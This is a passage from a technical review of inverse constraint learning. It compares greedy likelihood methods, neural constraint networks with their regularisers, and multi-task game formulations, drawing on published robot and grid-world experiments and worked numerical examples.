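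With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the divergence was very low but the false positive rate was high, because the algorithm had matched the demonstrations by forbidding what they happened to leave out. A close fit to the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right.

Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 because it gave few false positives and a fairly low divergence. They could identify the false positives because they had written the true constraints. A practitioner can approximate this check by inventing constraints in a simulator, sampling as many demonstrations as the real project has, and comparing thresholds on them.

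They used the same threshold for the 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, dividing the floor into one-foot squares and considering only constraints on states. They note that a lower threshold would have captured more of the obstacle but could also have added to the three safe cells that the algorithm marked by mistake. Chance alone could explain a few such mistakes, because the floor contains many cells. If each volunteer walked once and had a 10% chance of crossing a given safe cell under the model, that cell would go unvisited 19% of the time.

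*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) found the same benefit from more data, with false positives and divergence both falling sharply as the number of demonstrations grew. Even with few demonstrations, the method almost never added a constraint that the true system lacked. That result depends partly on the scoring, which counted an added constraint as false only if its predicted probability exceeded the true probability by more than a tolerance. The paper highlights the tolerance that gave the fewest false positives.

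### What "smallest" means

Researchers measure the size of a constraint set in several ways, and the measures can favour different sets.

The simplest way to measure a constraint set's size is to count its elements, but the result depends on what counts as one element. Scobee and Sastry propose counting minimal constraints, so that a ban on one state and a ban on one action each count as one. Liu and colleagues, in their survey, count state-action pairs. Their objective is the logarithm of the probability that a set rules out, minus a penalty α for each pair in the set. On the nine-by-nine grid, a ban on one state contains eight pairs and a ban on one action contains 81. Two banned states are therefore larger than one banned action by the first count (2 against 1) but smaller by the second (16 against 81).

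Size can also mean how much the agent may still do once the constraint is in place, which matters most to someone who plans to reuse the constraint on another task. The greedy algorithm measures neither kind of size directly. It picks the candidate that rules out the largest share of the behaviour the model expected.

A change to the four-route example separates the three. Suppose A and D each cross a patch of gravel, and the town has ten more gravel patches on roads unrelated to this trip. The candidates now include the feature "gravel" as well as the middle state of each route.

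| Constraint set | Minimal constraints | Places closed | Expected trips ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of A | 1 | 1 | 66.4% |
| Middle of A and middle of D | 2 | 2 | 66.6% |
| All gravel | 1 | 12 | 66.6% |

The greedy algorithm forbids all gravel because that scores 66.6%, against 66.4% for closing only the middle of A. Closing only the middle of A would explain the recordings almost as well and close one place instead of twelve. The difference in score comes from the probability of a trip by D, which lowers the divergence by 0.005. The algorithm rejected that same improvement when D was a separate candidate. The threshold doesn't prevent this because it applies to the candidate as a whole, so the evidence for closing A is enough to close D and ten unrelated patches too.

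A penalty on size helps only if it is applied to the right unit. If α applies to each minimal constraint, gravel beats A at any value of α, because both count as one. Applying α to each place closed instead makes A win unless α is below about 0.0002. When candidates differ greatly in how many places they close, a practitioner should therefore penalise each place closed, or start with narrow candidates and consider a broad one only when several narrow ones point to it.

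Published definitions often combine two of these measures. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe ICRL as a search for the minimal set of constraint functions that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Maximising likelihood first gives the wrong result, because even the smallest set that does so closes D as well as A. The minimal-constraint rule leaves D open only because it accepts a slightly lower likelihood to get a smaller set, and the threshold or the penalty determines how much lower.

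### Random outcomes and continuous states

When actions have random outcomes, Scobee and Sastry suggest treating the demonstrations as a sample from which runs that entered a forbidden state have been removed. If an action has a 10% chance of slipping into a forbidden state, the learner should divide the probabilities of its other outcomes by 0.9 and expect to see the action less often than the demonstrators took it.

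*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* instead uses chance constraints, which permit an action only if its probability of leading to the forbidden state in one step is at most a limit ψ. In the paper's simulated grid, an agent moved in its chosen direction 90% of the time and otherwise in one of the seven other directions at random. With ψ set to 0.25, the agent could not try to enter a forbidden cell, but it could walk beside one, with about a 1.4% risk of slipping in.

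The method can also learn the risk limit ψ from the recordings. Lowering ψ never makes the recordings less probable as long as it still permits everything the demonstrators did, so the algorithm sets ψ to the highest risk that any of them took. It sets ψ higher only when needed to leave every neighbouring state at least one permitted action. The learner thus forbids any risk greater than those demonstrated, which applies the forbid-unseen rule to levels of risk even though the choice of states follows the minimal-constraint rule.

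In a test with 100 demonstrations, the first three constraints made them far more probable, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. The fifth was still a true constraint, so stopping as soon as the gains shrank would have missed it. The sixth was a false constraint on a state at the boundary of the area that the demonstrators covered, while true constraints beyond that area remained undetected.

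When states are continuous, Φ can't be computed by stepping through a table. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, estimate it by simulation. They train a policy to behave like the model's noisy demonstrator, run it 10,000 times and count how many runs enter each candidate region. With that many runs, the estimate for any one region is within two percentage points of the policy's true rate more than 99.9% of the time. This covers only sampling error, and the policy may also differ from the model.

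The policy has to represent several routes at once, because a learner that only simulated the lower bridge would estimate a Φ of zero for the other two. Most methods for continuous actions learn a bell-shaped distribution around one preferred action, which commits the policy to a single strategy. Stocking and colleagues instead divide the actions into a few discrete choices, so the policy can give substantial probability to both turning left and turning right without favouring the middle.

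Nearly optimal demonstrators pose another problem. Almost every simulated run follows the best path, so the samples contain few of the worse routes that a constraint would force people to take. The researchers therefore simulate a more careless demonstrator and correct the results by weighting each run according to its reward.

On a simulated pendulum with 100 candidate cells, the method ranked the true constraint among the most likely after a few demonstrations. Its accuracy was similar to that of the earlier grid-based method on one of the two constraints tested and better on the other. The researchers also tried it on a one-tenth-scale car that a person steered by remote control around a track. All the slow computation happens before the first demonstration. When the driver swerved around an obstacle, the learner only had to strike out the regions the car had entered and take the highest-ranked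 region left on the list, so it could infer the obstacle in real time. The method can find only constraints that the designer put on the list, which also makes the results easy to interpret.

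## Keeping a neural constraint as permissive as the data allow

The greedy algorithm needs a list of candidate constraints, and a robot whose state consists of more than 100 continuous numbers has no natural list. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network and train it on the same maximum-entropy likelihood. For each state-action pair, the network returns ζ(s, a), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how permissible the pair is. The value of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the values of its steps, so a single step near 0 rules out the trajectory. The method also needs only a simulator in which a policy can run, whereas the greedy algorithm needs a model of how actions change the state.

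### Training the network

In the likelihood formula, ζ(τ) takes the place of the yes-or-no test of whether a trajectory breaks the constraint. Raising the values along the demonstrations makes them more probable. Raising values anywhere else enlarges Z, the sum over all allowed trajectories, and makes the demonstrations less probable. The direction in which to change the network's weights therefore has two parts:

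gradient = average of ∇log ζ(τ) over demonstrated trajectories − average of ∇log ζ(τ) over generated trajectories

The generated trajectories come from a policy that the learner trains under the current constraint. Each update raises the values of places the demonstrator visits and lowers those of places the learner visits. The two effects cancel in places both visit equally often.

To train the policy, the learner maximises nominal reward while keeping the expected value of 1 − ζ(τ) within a small budget. It weights this expected value by a multiplier λ, which it raises while the policy exceeds the budget and lowers otherwise. A budget of zero would exclude every policy, because the network's output approaches 1 but never reaches it. Anwar and colleagues describe their budget as very small, although their list of settings gives it as 0.0.

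The constraint is stricter on a whole run than on its individual steps because the steps' values are multiplied. If every step of a 200-step run has a value of 0.99, the run has a value of 0.13 and a cost of 0.87.

Retraining the policy after every change to the constraint network would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues update the network up to ten times for each policy. They correct for the outdated trajectories by weighting each step by the ratio of the network's new value for that step to its old one. They stop sooner if the policy implied by the new constraint is too far from the one that generated the trajectories.

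### The pull towards "allowed"

Likelihood alone favours forbidding everything undemonstrated, so Anwar and colleagues add a regulariser, a term that favours simpler solutions:

−δ × sum of |1 − ζ(τ)| over the demonstrated and generated trajectories

The constant δ lies between 0 and 1. The term rewards values close to 1. Its purpose is to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits chance features of a small sample, and to leave only the few constraints that best explain the demonstrations.

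The four-route example shows how strong the pull is. Give the middle state of each route its own value, starting at 0.9, and suppose the learner's trips follow the maximum-entropy formula. Let d be the share of demonstrated trips through a state and p the share of generated trips. If the regulariser uses the average over each set of trips, the slope of the objective with respect to the state's value ζ is

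(d − p)/ζ + δ(d + p)

Training raises a value whose slope is positive and lowers one whose slope is negative.

| State | d | p | Slope, no regulariser | Slope, δ = 0.1 | Slope, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.664 | −0.738 | −0.672 | −0.140 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.244 | +0.506 | +0.601 | +1.356 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.090 | +0.233 | +0.272 | +0.584 |
| D | 0 | 0.0016 | −0.0018 | −0.0017 | −0.0003 |
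| An alley on none of the routes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With δ = 0.9, the regulariser cancels 81% of the downward push on A and the same fraction on D, because the push and the regulariser's upward pull are both proportional to how often the learner visits the state. The regulariser therefore can't separate A, which the demonstrator visibly avoided, from D, where there was nothing to gain. At any δ below 1, the push on an undemonstrated state that the learner visits is stronger than the pull, so both values fall. A's falls about 400 times as fast, and D stays open only if training ends before its value has dropped far. In this example, the number of updates limits the constraint more than δ does.

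The regulariser does help with states that both the demonstrator and the learner visit. Once A is closed, the model sends 72.7% of trips through B, while the demonstrator happened to use it for 70%. Likelihood alone would then lower the value of B, with a slope of −0.031, even though B is safe. With the regulariser at δ = 0.1, the slope becomes +0.112, so the value rises.

These figures depend on averaging the term. Anwar and colleagues write it as a sum, which over ten generated trips makes its pull on A ten times as strong. With δ = 0.9, A's slope would then be +5.24, and training would reopen the route with the strongest evidence against it. A value of δ copied from a paper therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whether the paper sums or averages. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write the term as an average, but they omit δ and print a plus sign in an objective to be maximised,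 so code that followed their formula literally would reward prohibitions.

Another problem is that the regulariser has almost no effect on long runs. Over 1,000 steps with a value of 0.99 each, ζ(τ) is about 0.00004, and changing the value of any one step barely affects it. The likelihood uses logarithms, so its effect on each step does not shrink. Applying the regulariser to each step separately avoids the problem.

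The survey describes the regulariser as a sparsity penalty, like the ℓ1 norm, which sums the absolute values of all costs. A penalty that counted every state once, however rarely the learner visits it, would give a different result. If closing a state adds a penalty of α, the slope for an undemonstrated state is α − p/ζ. With α = 0.1, the slope is −0.64 for A and +0.10 for D, so A closes and D stays open, as the minimal-constraint rule requires.

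### Where neither set of trajectories goes

The alley in the last row has a slope of zero at every δ. Neither the demonstrator nor the learner ever enters it, so neither the likelihood nor the regulariser affects its value directly. The network still gives it a value, which depends on how the weights fitted to other places generalise to it.

Suppose the network takes map coordinates as input, and the three bridges cross the river in the order lower, upper, third. After training, it outputs low values at the lower bridge and high values at the upper one. A smooth function that rises from the lower bridge to the upper one will probably stay high at the third, so the learner may treat the third bridge as allowed. If the third bridge were on the far side of the lower one, the same network would probably forbid it. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the third bridge in either case.

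Anwar and colleagues use small networks, with one layer of 20 units or two layers of 40. The units level off for extreme inputs, so the network's output settles at some constant for inputs far from the data. That constant may be close to 0 or 1, and it looks just as confident as a value based on thousands of visits.

Increasing δ can change these values only indirectly, through the shared weights. A direct remedy would be to sample extra points from the whole state space and apply the regulariser there too. The network would then treat states without evidence as allowed, which would make the minimal-constraint rule explicit but would not make those states any safer.

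### Results in the training environments

Anwar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In LapGridWorld, an agent on a rectangular track earns a reward of 3 each time it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. The designers want it to drive clockwise around the track, but an agent trained only on the reward moves on and off the same tile repeatedly and earns more than the demonstrator. The learner received one demonstration of 200 steps.

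The other two environments use simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant, which earn reward for distance covered in any direction. Moving backwards is easier, so the researchers forbade every position more than three units behind the start. The learner had 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps for the half-cheetah and 45 of 500 steps for the ant.

In all three environments, the learner reached the demonstrator's level of performance. So did a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the learner's and adds the classifier's output to the reward. A plain classifier, trained to separate demonstrations from the runs of an unconstrained agent, did much worse.

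Every forbidden behaviour in these tests was attractive, like the lower bridge, and the tests ran on the demonstrated task. They could therefore show that a constraint lacked a needed prohibition, but were unlikely to show that it included an unnecessary one. Anwar and colleagues did not find that the GAIL variant's constraint was too strict until they transferred it to other robots, a test described in a later section.

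The effect of δ is also unclear. Anwar and colleagues set it to 0.5 for LapGridWorld and the half-cheetah and 0.6 for the ant, and they report no comparison with other values. Their ablations remove only the reweighting of old trajectories and the early stopping, both of which were important on the half-cheetah.

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) compares its method with that of Anwar and colleagues and with the GAIL variant, using the mean squared difference between the learned constraint and the true one. The table gives averages over five runs.

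| Environment | GAIL variant | Anwar and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart with a pole, must move right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart with a pole, must stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If a constraint is either on or off, a network that answered 0.5 everywhere would score 0.25. The method of Anwar and colleagues scored worse than that on both robots. However, these tests come from a competing group, Gaurav and colleagues, who suggest that the method may need careful tuning for each constraint.

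On the half-cheetah, however, Anwar and colleagues' method matched the demonstrator's pattern of visits better than the other method did, with an average mismatch of 7.5 against 10.2, although both figures varied widely between runs. As with the greedy algorithm, a close match to the demonstrations doesn't show that the constraint is right.

### Other ways to keep the constraint loose

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes policy entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are, as an indirect regulariser. Rewarding entropy changes the learner's policy, which changes the trajectories it generates and so the constraint. A more random learner visits more places. In the four-route example with A closed, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the share of generated trips through D from 0.5% to 14%, so training lowers D's value much faster. The next section explains this effect.

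Anwar and colleagues include an entropy term in their formula but set its weight to zero in every experiment, so their results don't measure its effect on violations or reward. Gaurav and colleagues leave entropy out and report no sign of overfitting.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies the related problem of learning from the moments when a human steps in. It shows that entropy regularisation in that setting amounts to a reward of zero for everything the interventions leave allowed, and argues that a reward based on an existing policy's preferences is better in most practical cases. In constraint learning, such a reward would keep the learner close to familiar routes, so its trajectories would give less reason to forbid places like D.

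Gaurav and colleagues learn soft constraints, which limit expected cost to a budget. They maximise the cost of the learner's past policies while keeping the demonstrator's expected cost within the budget. They also give little weight to learner trajectories that resemble the demonstrations, so that behaviour common to both doesn't become costly, although this improved the results only slightly. They report sharp constraints without a separate regulariser.

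In tests by Gaurav and colleagues, a larger budget made the learned constraint less permissive. When they raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 on the two grids, high costs spread over more state-action pairs and the error grew. One likely reason is that their network can't assign a cost above 1 to any step, so it has to assign high costs to more steps to exceed a larger budget. They report the shape of the constraint for these budgets but don't compare violations or reward.

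In their highway test, each method learned from about 100 recorded drives how large a gap cars should keep. At around 40 metres per second (144 km/h), their method required 125 to 150 metres between the centres of the cars, while the other two were stricter and required 160 to 180. The other two also assigned high costs to more of the situations the recorded drivers had been in, and to some very large gaps. Nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, but forbidding a car from being far behind another is hard to justify.

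Subramanian and colleagues' method starts strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate. They tested it at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on a simulated walking robot with 150 demonstrations. Violations and reward both fell as the level rose. Across their simulated robots, levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance between the two.

At a 70% confidence level, the violation rate in training fell below 30% in every simulated environment except a difficult pendulum task. Subramanian and colleagues treat this as agreement with the chosen level, but that level is the probability that the constraint is strict enough. The violation rate also depends on the policy, which can break a strict constraint if it is badly trained or stay safe under a loose one if it is cautious.

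Standard methods search for the constraint, the Lagrange multiplier λ and the policy in three nested levels. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that λ is redundant for a broad class of costs. If every positive multiple of a permitted cost is also permitted, the learner can absorb λ into the cost c and train the policy on the reward r − c. Learning c is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The network of Anwar and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because its cost can't exceed 1.

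Without that cap, costs can grow without limit. Hugessen and colleagues first tried clipping them to a fixed range, then replaced the clipping with a penalty on the squared cost of the demonstrated steps only, because those steps are safe and should have zero cost. The penalty therefore does not pull undemonstrated places towards "allowed". The four-route calculation suggests that this loses little, since an averaged regulariser with δ below 1 never reversed the push there.

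The results are averages over five simulated robots with five runs each. Replacing the clipping with the penalty raised the reward earned before the first violation, and the increase was significant on three of four summary statistics. The violation rate rose slightly, but not significantly. A version with two further changes to the training did better than an existing implementation of the method of Anwar and colleagues on all four statistics for reward and on three for violations. It used a different algorithm to train the policy, which could explain part of the gap, and its results varied a lot between runs.

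A test on a small driving robot shows the same trade-off. In *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the nominal reward was speed and the constraint was to keep to the right-hand lane. One policy trained on a hand-designed reward and another trained by full reward inference mostly kept to the lane but hardly moved. The policy with the learned constraint drove much farther but spent more time outside its lane. On the larger track, it still spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as a policy trained on speed alone.

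Liu and colleagues object that a penalty learned as part of a reward may not carry over to a new task, as in their example of the state with a penalty of 1.5. Hugessen and colleagues reply that a user can treat the learned penalty as a constraint and find a new weight for it on each task. Finding that weight requires solving the constrained problem, so Liu and colleagues doubt that this approach is simpler.

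### What recent work uses

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one regulariser. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also ask whether ordinary reward inference can replace the three nested levels. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* keeps all three levels and leaves the cost threshold to the user. Shah and colleagues control the size of the constraint with the threshold of a greedy search. Zhang and colleagues regularise with higher-reward trajectories that the demonstrator did not choose, and a later section covers this approach.

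### Choosing the strength without the true constraint

A practitioner who can't score a constraint against the true one can still get two checks from the demonstrations.

The first check detects a constraint that is too loose. If the demonstrator was nearly optimal, a learner under the right constraint shouldn't earn clearly more nominal reward than the demonstrator did. In the four-route example, the demonstrated trips average 3.3 steps. A learner that follows the maximum-entropy formula averages 3.29 steps with A closed and 2.43 with A open, so the shorter trips would reveal a regulariser strong enough to reopen A. The learner must be about as random as the demonstrator, because a less random one would earn more even under the right constraint.

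To detect a constraint that is too strict, a practitioner can hold back some demonstrations and count how many the learned constraint forbids. Gaurav and colleagues track a similar figure during training, the percentage of demonstrations that satisfy the current constraint. When they replaced their way of adjusting the constraint with the more common one based on a penalty weight λ, this percentage rose and then declined, so a practitioner should check it throughout training.

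Neither check can detect a needless prohibition on D, because closing D as well as A changes the learner's average only from 3.29 steps to 3.27, and no held-back trip is likely to use D. Many strengths will therefore pass both checks. The minimal-constraint rule selects the one that forbids the least, but a practitioner who fears violations the constraint fails to cover more than lost reward might choose a stricter one.

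Because α is a penalty for each forbidden state, the 3/N threshold suggested for the greedy algorithm, where N is the number of demonstrations, can also serve as a starting value for α, with the same caveats. This avoids finding a starting value by trial and error.

The confidence method lets a user make the choice by setting the confidence required in the constraint and the reward the policy must earn. If the policy earns too little, the user can accept a lower confidence instead of collecting more demonstrations. On the walking robot, Subramanian and colleagues fixed the confidence at 80% and raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200. The number of demonstrations needed rose with the required reward. With 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations, the violation rate eventually fell below 20%, and the reward increased with the number of demonstrations.

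Whatever the regulariser's strength δ, a practitioner should train the network several times from different random starting weights. Where the runs disagree, the values probably come from extrapolation, and tuning δ won't settle them. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data determine a value, since networks of the same design can extrapolate in the same way. Where the data do determine the value, δ is the main remaining choice.

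## Adding demonstrations of other tasks

A few trips on a different errand can show whether route D is safe, if that errand gives the demonstrator a reason to use D. A regulariser or a few more trips on the same errand cannot show this.

Suppose a parcel is waiting halfway along D, and collecting it earns seven units of reward, which makes D as appealing as a route of length 1. With A closed, the maximum-entropy model predicts that the demonstrator will take D on 84% of trips if it is open. A single trip through D shows that it is allowed. If D is open, the chance that three trips all miss it is only 0.4%, so three such trips raise the probability that D is forbidden from 10% to 97%. Ten trips on the original errand raised it to only 10.5%.

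In 2018, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* posed the problem of learning one constraint shared by several tasks. Kim and colleagues later developed a method for this problem that works with neural networks and standard reinforcement learning. They start with a single task, which they treat as a game between two players.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

The policy player chooses how to act, and the constraint player chooses a constraint from a fixed class of candidates. Write J(π, c) for the expected total cost of policy π under constraint c, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. Each round has two steps:

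1. The policy player finds the policy with the most nominal reward among those that cost no more than the demonstrator's under the current constraint.
2. The constraint player picks the candidate c that makes J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) as large as possible on average over the policies from all rounds so far. A regularisation term steadies its choices.

The constraint player has to consider the old policies too. Otherwise it could drop a prohibition as soon as the learner began to obey it.

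Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round produces a constraint whose best policy π satisfies

J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r) and J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T

Here r is the nominal reward, c* is the true constraint and T is the number of steps in a run. The regret ε̄ measures how much worse the constraint player did per step than it would have by always playing the best single candidate. With a suitable method of choosing the constraint, the regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. With 1,000 steps and a regret of 0.01, the learner's excess cost is at most 10.

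The reward half of the proof holds because the demonstrator's own policy always meets the cost limit in step 1, so the best policy within that limit earns at least as much reward.

For the safety half, the learner's cost is never higher than the demonstrator's under the constraint in force, so the constraint player's score is never above zero. If the learner kept violating c* more than the demonstrator did, playing c* throughout would have scored better. So the average excess violation can't exceed the regret. c* must be one of the candidates, but the game doesn't have to find it.

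Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated four-legged ant that earns reward for moving in one direction. One constraint kept it on one side of a slanted line, and another limited its speed to 0.75. The learner received 20 demonstrations and could choose only constraints that were linear in position or speed. The table compares the learner's results with the demonstrator's under the true reward and constraint, averaged over three runs.

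| Constraint | Rounds | Error in the constraint | Learner's extra reward | Learner's extra violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Speed | 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |

After one round, the position constraint made the learner too cautious and the speed constraint made it reckless. Further rounds largely corrected both errors. When the researchers added random noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but it still earned more reward than the demonstrator and was just as safe, as the theorem predicts.

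Kim and colleagues also compared the game with an adapted version of the 2018 method, which violated the position constraint by 1,958 more than the demonstrator did. The original method samples whole trajectories, which they considered infeasible for runs of over 1,000 steps, so they searched over policies instead.

### Why an exploring learner forbids too much

The guarantee doesn't cover reusing the constraint on another task. Reuse requires the constraint itself to be correct, and a learner that explores infers one that is too large.

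Kim and colleagues train the constraint network to output 1 on the learner's steps and −1 on the demonstrator's, and they penalise the squared error. If a state accounts for a share p of the learner's steps and a share d of the demonstrator's, the output with the smallest error is

(p − d) / (p + d)

When the demonstrator never visits the state, d is 0 and the best output is 1, no matter how small p is. A flexible network would therefore eventually give A and D the same output, although the learner takes D on only 0.49% of its trips once A is closed. An undemonstrated state avoids this output only if the learner never visits it, and a learner that keeps some randomness eventually visits every state it can reach. The problem didn't arise in the ant tests because a linear constraint can't single out unvisited places.

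Forbidding everything the demonstrator skipped would be correct if the demonstrator visited every safe state. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that one round with a perfect classifier is then enough to find the states to avoid, but they acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. With several tasks, only the combined demonstrations have to cover the safe states.

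### One constraint for every task

In the multi-task game, each task has its own known reward and demonstrations, but all tasks share one constraint. In every round, the learner trains a separate policy for each task under that constraint. Then, from the candidates that keep every demonstrator within the budget, the constraint player chooses the one that best separates the learner's policies from the demonstrators', summed over the tasks. If the constraint is hard, a single visit to a state by a demonstrator in any task therefore rules out every candidate that forbids that state.

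Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze where the ant could walk through the walls at a cost of one unit per step. The ten tasks had different goals in the rightmost column, and each could start from the top left or the bottom left. The learner never interacted with the true maze. To map the learned constraint, they divided the maze into cells, averaged the network's output over 100,000 points in each cell and counted averages above 0.5 as walls.

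A network trained on one task predicted nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or the maximum of their outputs also gave poor maps, probably because each network treats cells its own demonstrator skipped as walls. If one demonstrator crosses a cell and the other nine don't, nine networks may classify it as a wall. The average is then about 0.9 and the maximum is 1, so the cell stays closed even though one demonstration shows it is safe.

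A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls. The learner matched the demonstrators' reward and violations after one round, although the map took longer to become accurate. The reported performance covers only the ten demonstrated tasks, so it doesn't measure how well the constraint works for an eleventh goal.

### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which demonstrations identify the true constraint everywhere. The condition requires as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 648 for the nine-by-nine grid with eight moves.

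If we describe each policy by how much time it spends on each of the 648 pairs, the constraint is a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies. Two points fix a line and three fix a plane, so fixing this boundary takes 648 points. Each point must lie on the boundary, and none may be a mixture of the others.

Each demonstrator has to reach the constraint's limit to help show where it lies. For example, a hospital might require that a porter's minutes in the X-ray room, plus twice the minutes in the isotope store, not exceed ten per shift. A porter who works only in the X-ray room spends ten minutes there, and one who works only in the store spends five. The line through these two points is the limit. A third porter needs only two minutes in the X-ray room, so his shifts show that two minutes are permitted but not where the limit lies.

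The best sign that a demonstrator is at the constraint limit is that a forbidden policy would have earned more reward. An optimal demonstrator below the limit could have increased their reward by mixing in a little of that policy. Demonstrations of easy tasks, where the best unconstrained policy is already safe, therefore don't show where the limit is.

The lemma fits budgets better than outright bans. Its conditions exclude a demonstrator who never takes some available action, but a ban requires demonstrators to avoid the forbidden actions entirely. With a ban, some task has to lead a demonstrator through each safe pair, and some task has to make each forbidden pair attractive enough that avoiding it is evidence that it is forbidden.

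Kim and colleagues consider full identification too strong a goal, because a learner needs accurate constraints only in the states its rewards will lead it to. They also prove that, given demonstrations of enough tasks drawn at random from a fixed source, the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrators on new tasks from that source, in both reward and safety.

The number of tasks needed can still be large. With 1,000 candidate constraints, 95% confidence and a tolerated error of 0.1 per step, the formula in the proof gives about 2,100 tasks. A million candidates would require about 3,500, and halving the tolerated error would quadruple the number. These are worst-case figures, and the maze needed only ten tasks.

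The second guarantee also concerns an average over tasks. If 1% of future tasks lead across the third bridge, there is a 90% chance that ten sampled tasks include none of them. The learned constraint could be wrong about that bridge and still do well on average. A practitioner should therefore compare the planned tasks with the demonstrated ones and add demonstrations for any rare kind of task that carries a serious risk.

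### Training a safety filter from the learned constraint

A learned constraint can also provide the unsafe examples needed to train a safety filter. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, from October 2025, adapts the game by replacing the reward with a reference controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. Each round compares the demonstrations with runs in which a filter based on the current constraint is applied to this controller. After the last round, the constraint is used to label states from new, unfiltered runs as safe or unsafe, and a barrier function is trained on those labels.

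The paper compared the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels and with an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, then the percentage that entered the failure set.

| Scenario | Edge of the data | Learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, round obstacle | 9.8 / 0 | 80.6 / 0 | 86.2 / 0 |
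| Inverted pendulum | 95.0 / 5.0 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 99.4 / 0.6 |
| Car, square obstacle | 6.4 / 69.3 | 97.6 / 1.8 | 99.6 / 0.3 |
| Quadrotor above the ground | 0 / 75.0 | 77.2 / 17.1 | 98.0 / 1.5 |

With the filter of Castañeda and colleagues, which labels the results of improbable actions as unsafe, the quadrotor collided in 65.7% of runs. With the learned constraint, it crashed in about one run in six. Some of these crashes came from a training shortcut that replaced the barrier function with a coarse search over commands until the last round. Without the shortcut, training took about 25% longer, but collisions fell to 9.3% and the success rate rose to 87.6%.

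The simple robot's demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, and the learned constraint was too restrictive because it also marked the area farther away as unsafe. A demonstrator who strays from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety has a similar effect. The results also depend heavily on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe labels, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across scenarios. The paper describes an extension to several tasks with different reference controllers but doesn't test it.

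### What the tasks have to share

Pooling demonstrations assumes that every task has the same dynamics, meaning that the same action in the same state has the same effect. Qadri and colleagues show that this matters because the game forbids both the states where something has already gone wrong and the states from which failure is inevitable, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube. Safe demonstrators avoid both, so their behaviour can't separate the two sets.

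Suppose a truck brakes at 4 m/s² and a car at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the truck needs 50 metres to stop and the car needs 25. A constraint learned from truck drivers forbids travelling at that speed within 50 metres of a wall, which is needlessly strict for the car. A constraint learned from car drivers allows the truck to travel at that speed 40 metres from the wall, where it can no longer stop in time. A planner that looks ahead would detect that the truck is bound to enter a forbidden state, but a filter that checks only the current state would not.

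Qadri and colleagues tested two versions of a simulated vehicle, one more agile than the other, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the backward reachable tubes the researchers had computed separately. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage, since training a policy for each task took too much computation to add many more tasks. For future work, they suggest collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids, which should come closer to the original failure set.

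The tasks must also share the constraint. If night porters may use a corridor that is closed to day porters, a learner given both groups' recordings will infer that everyone may use it. Adding the time of day to the state description fixes this, provided the designer knows that time matters.

Each task also needs a known reward. Inferring the reward from the same demonstrations is risky if the method ignores the constraint. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that such a method can include the constraint in the reward as a penalty. A learner given that reward would avoid the forbidden states anyway, so the game would be unlikely to forbid them.

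### Places where no task leads

Varied demonstrators help only if they go to different places. Shah and colleagues' grass-lovers and rock-lovers travelled between the same two corners, so neither type had a reason to visit the dry tiles that the algorithm wrongly forbade. The rate of false prohibitions fell at first as demonstrations were added, then levelled off. With 20 demonstrations, the rate rose slightly as the grid grew from 25 cells to 100.

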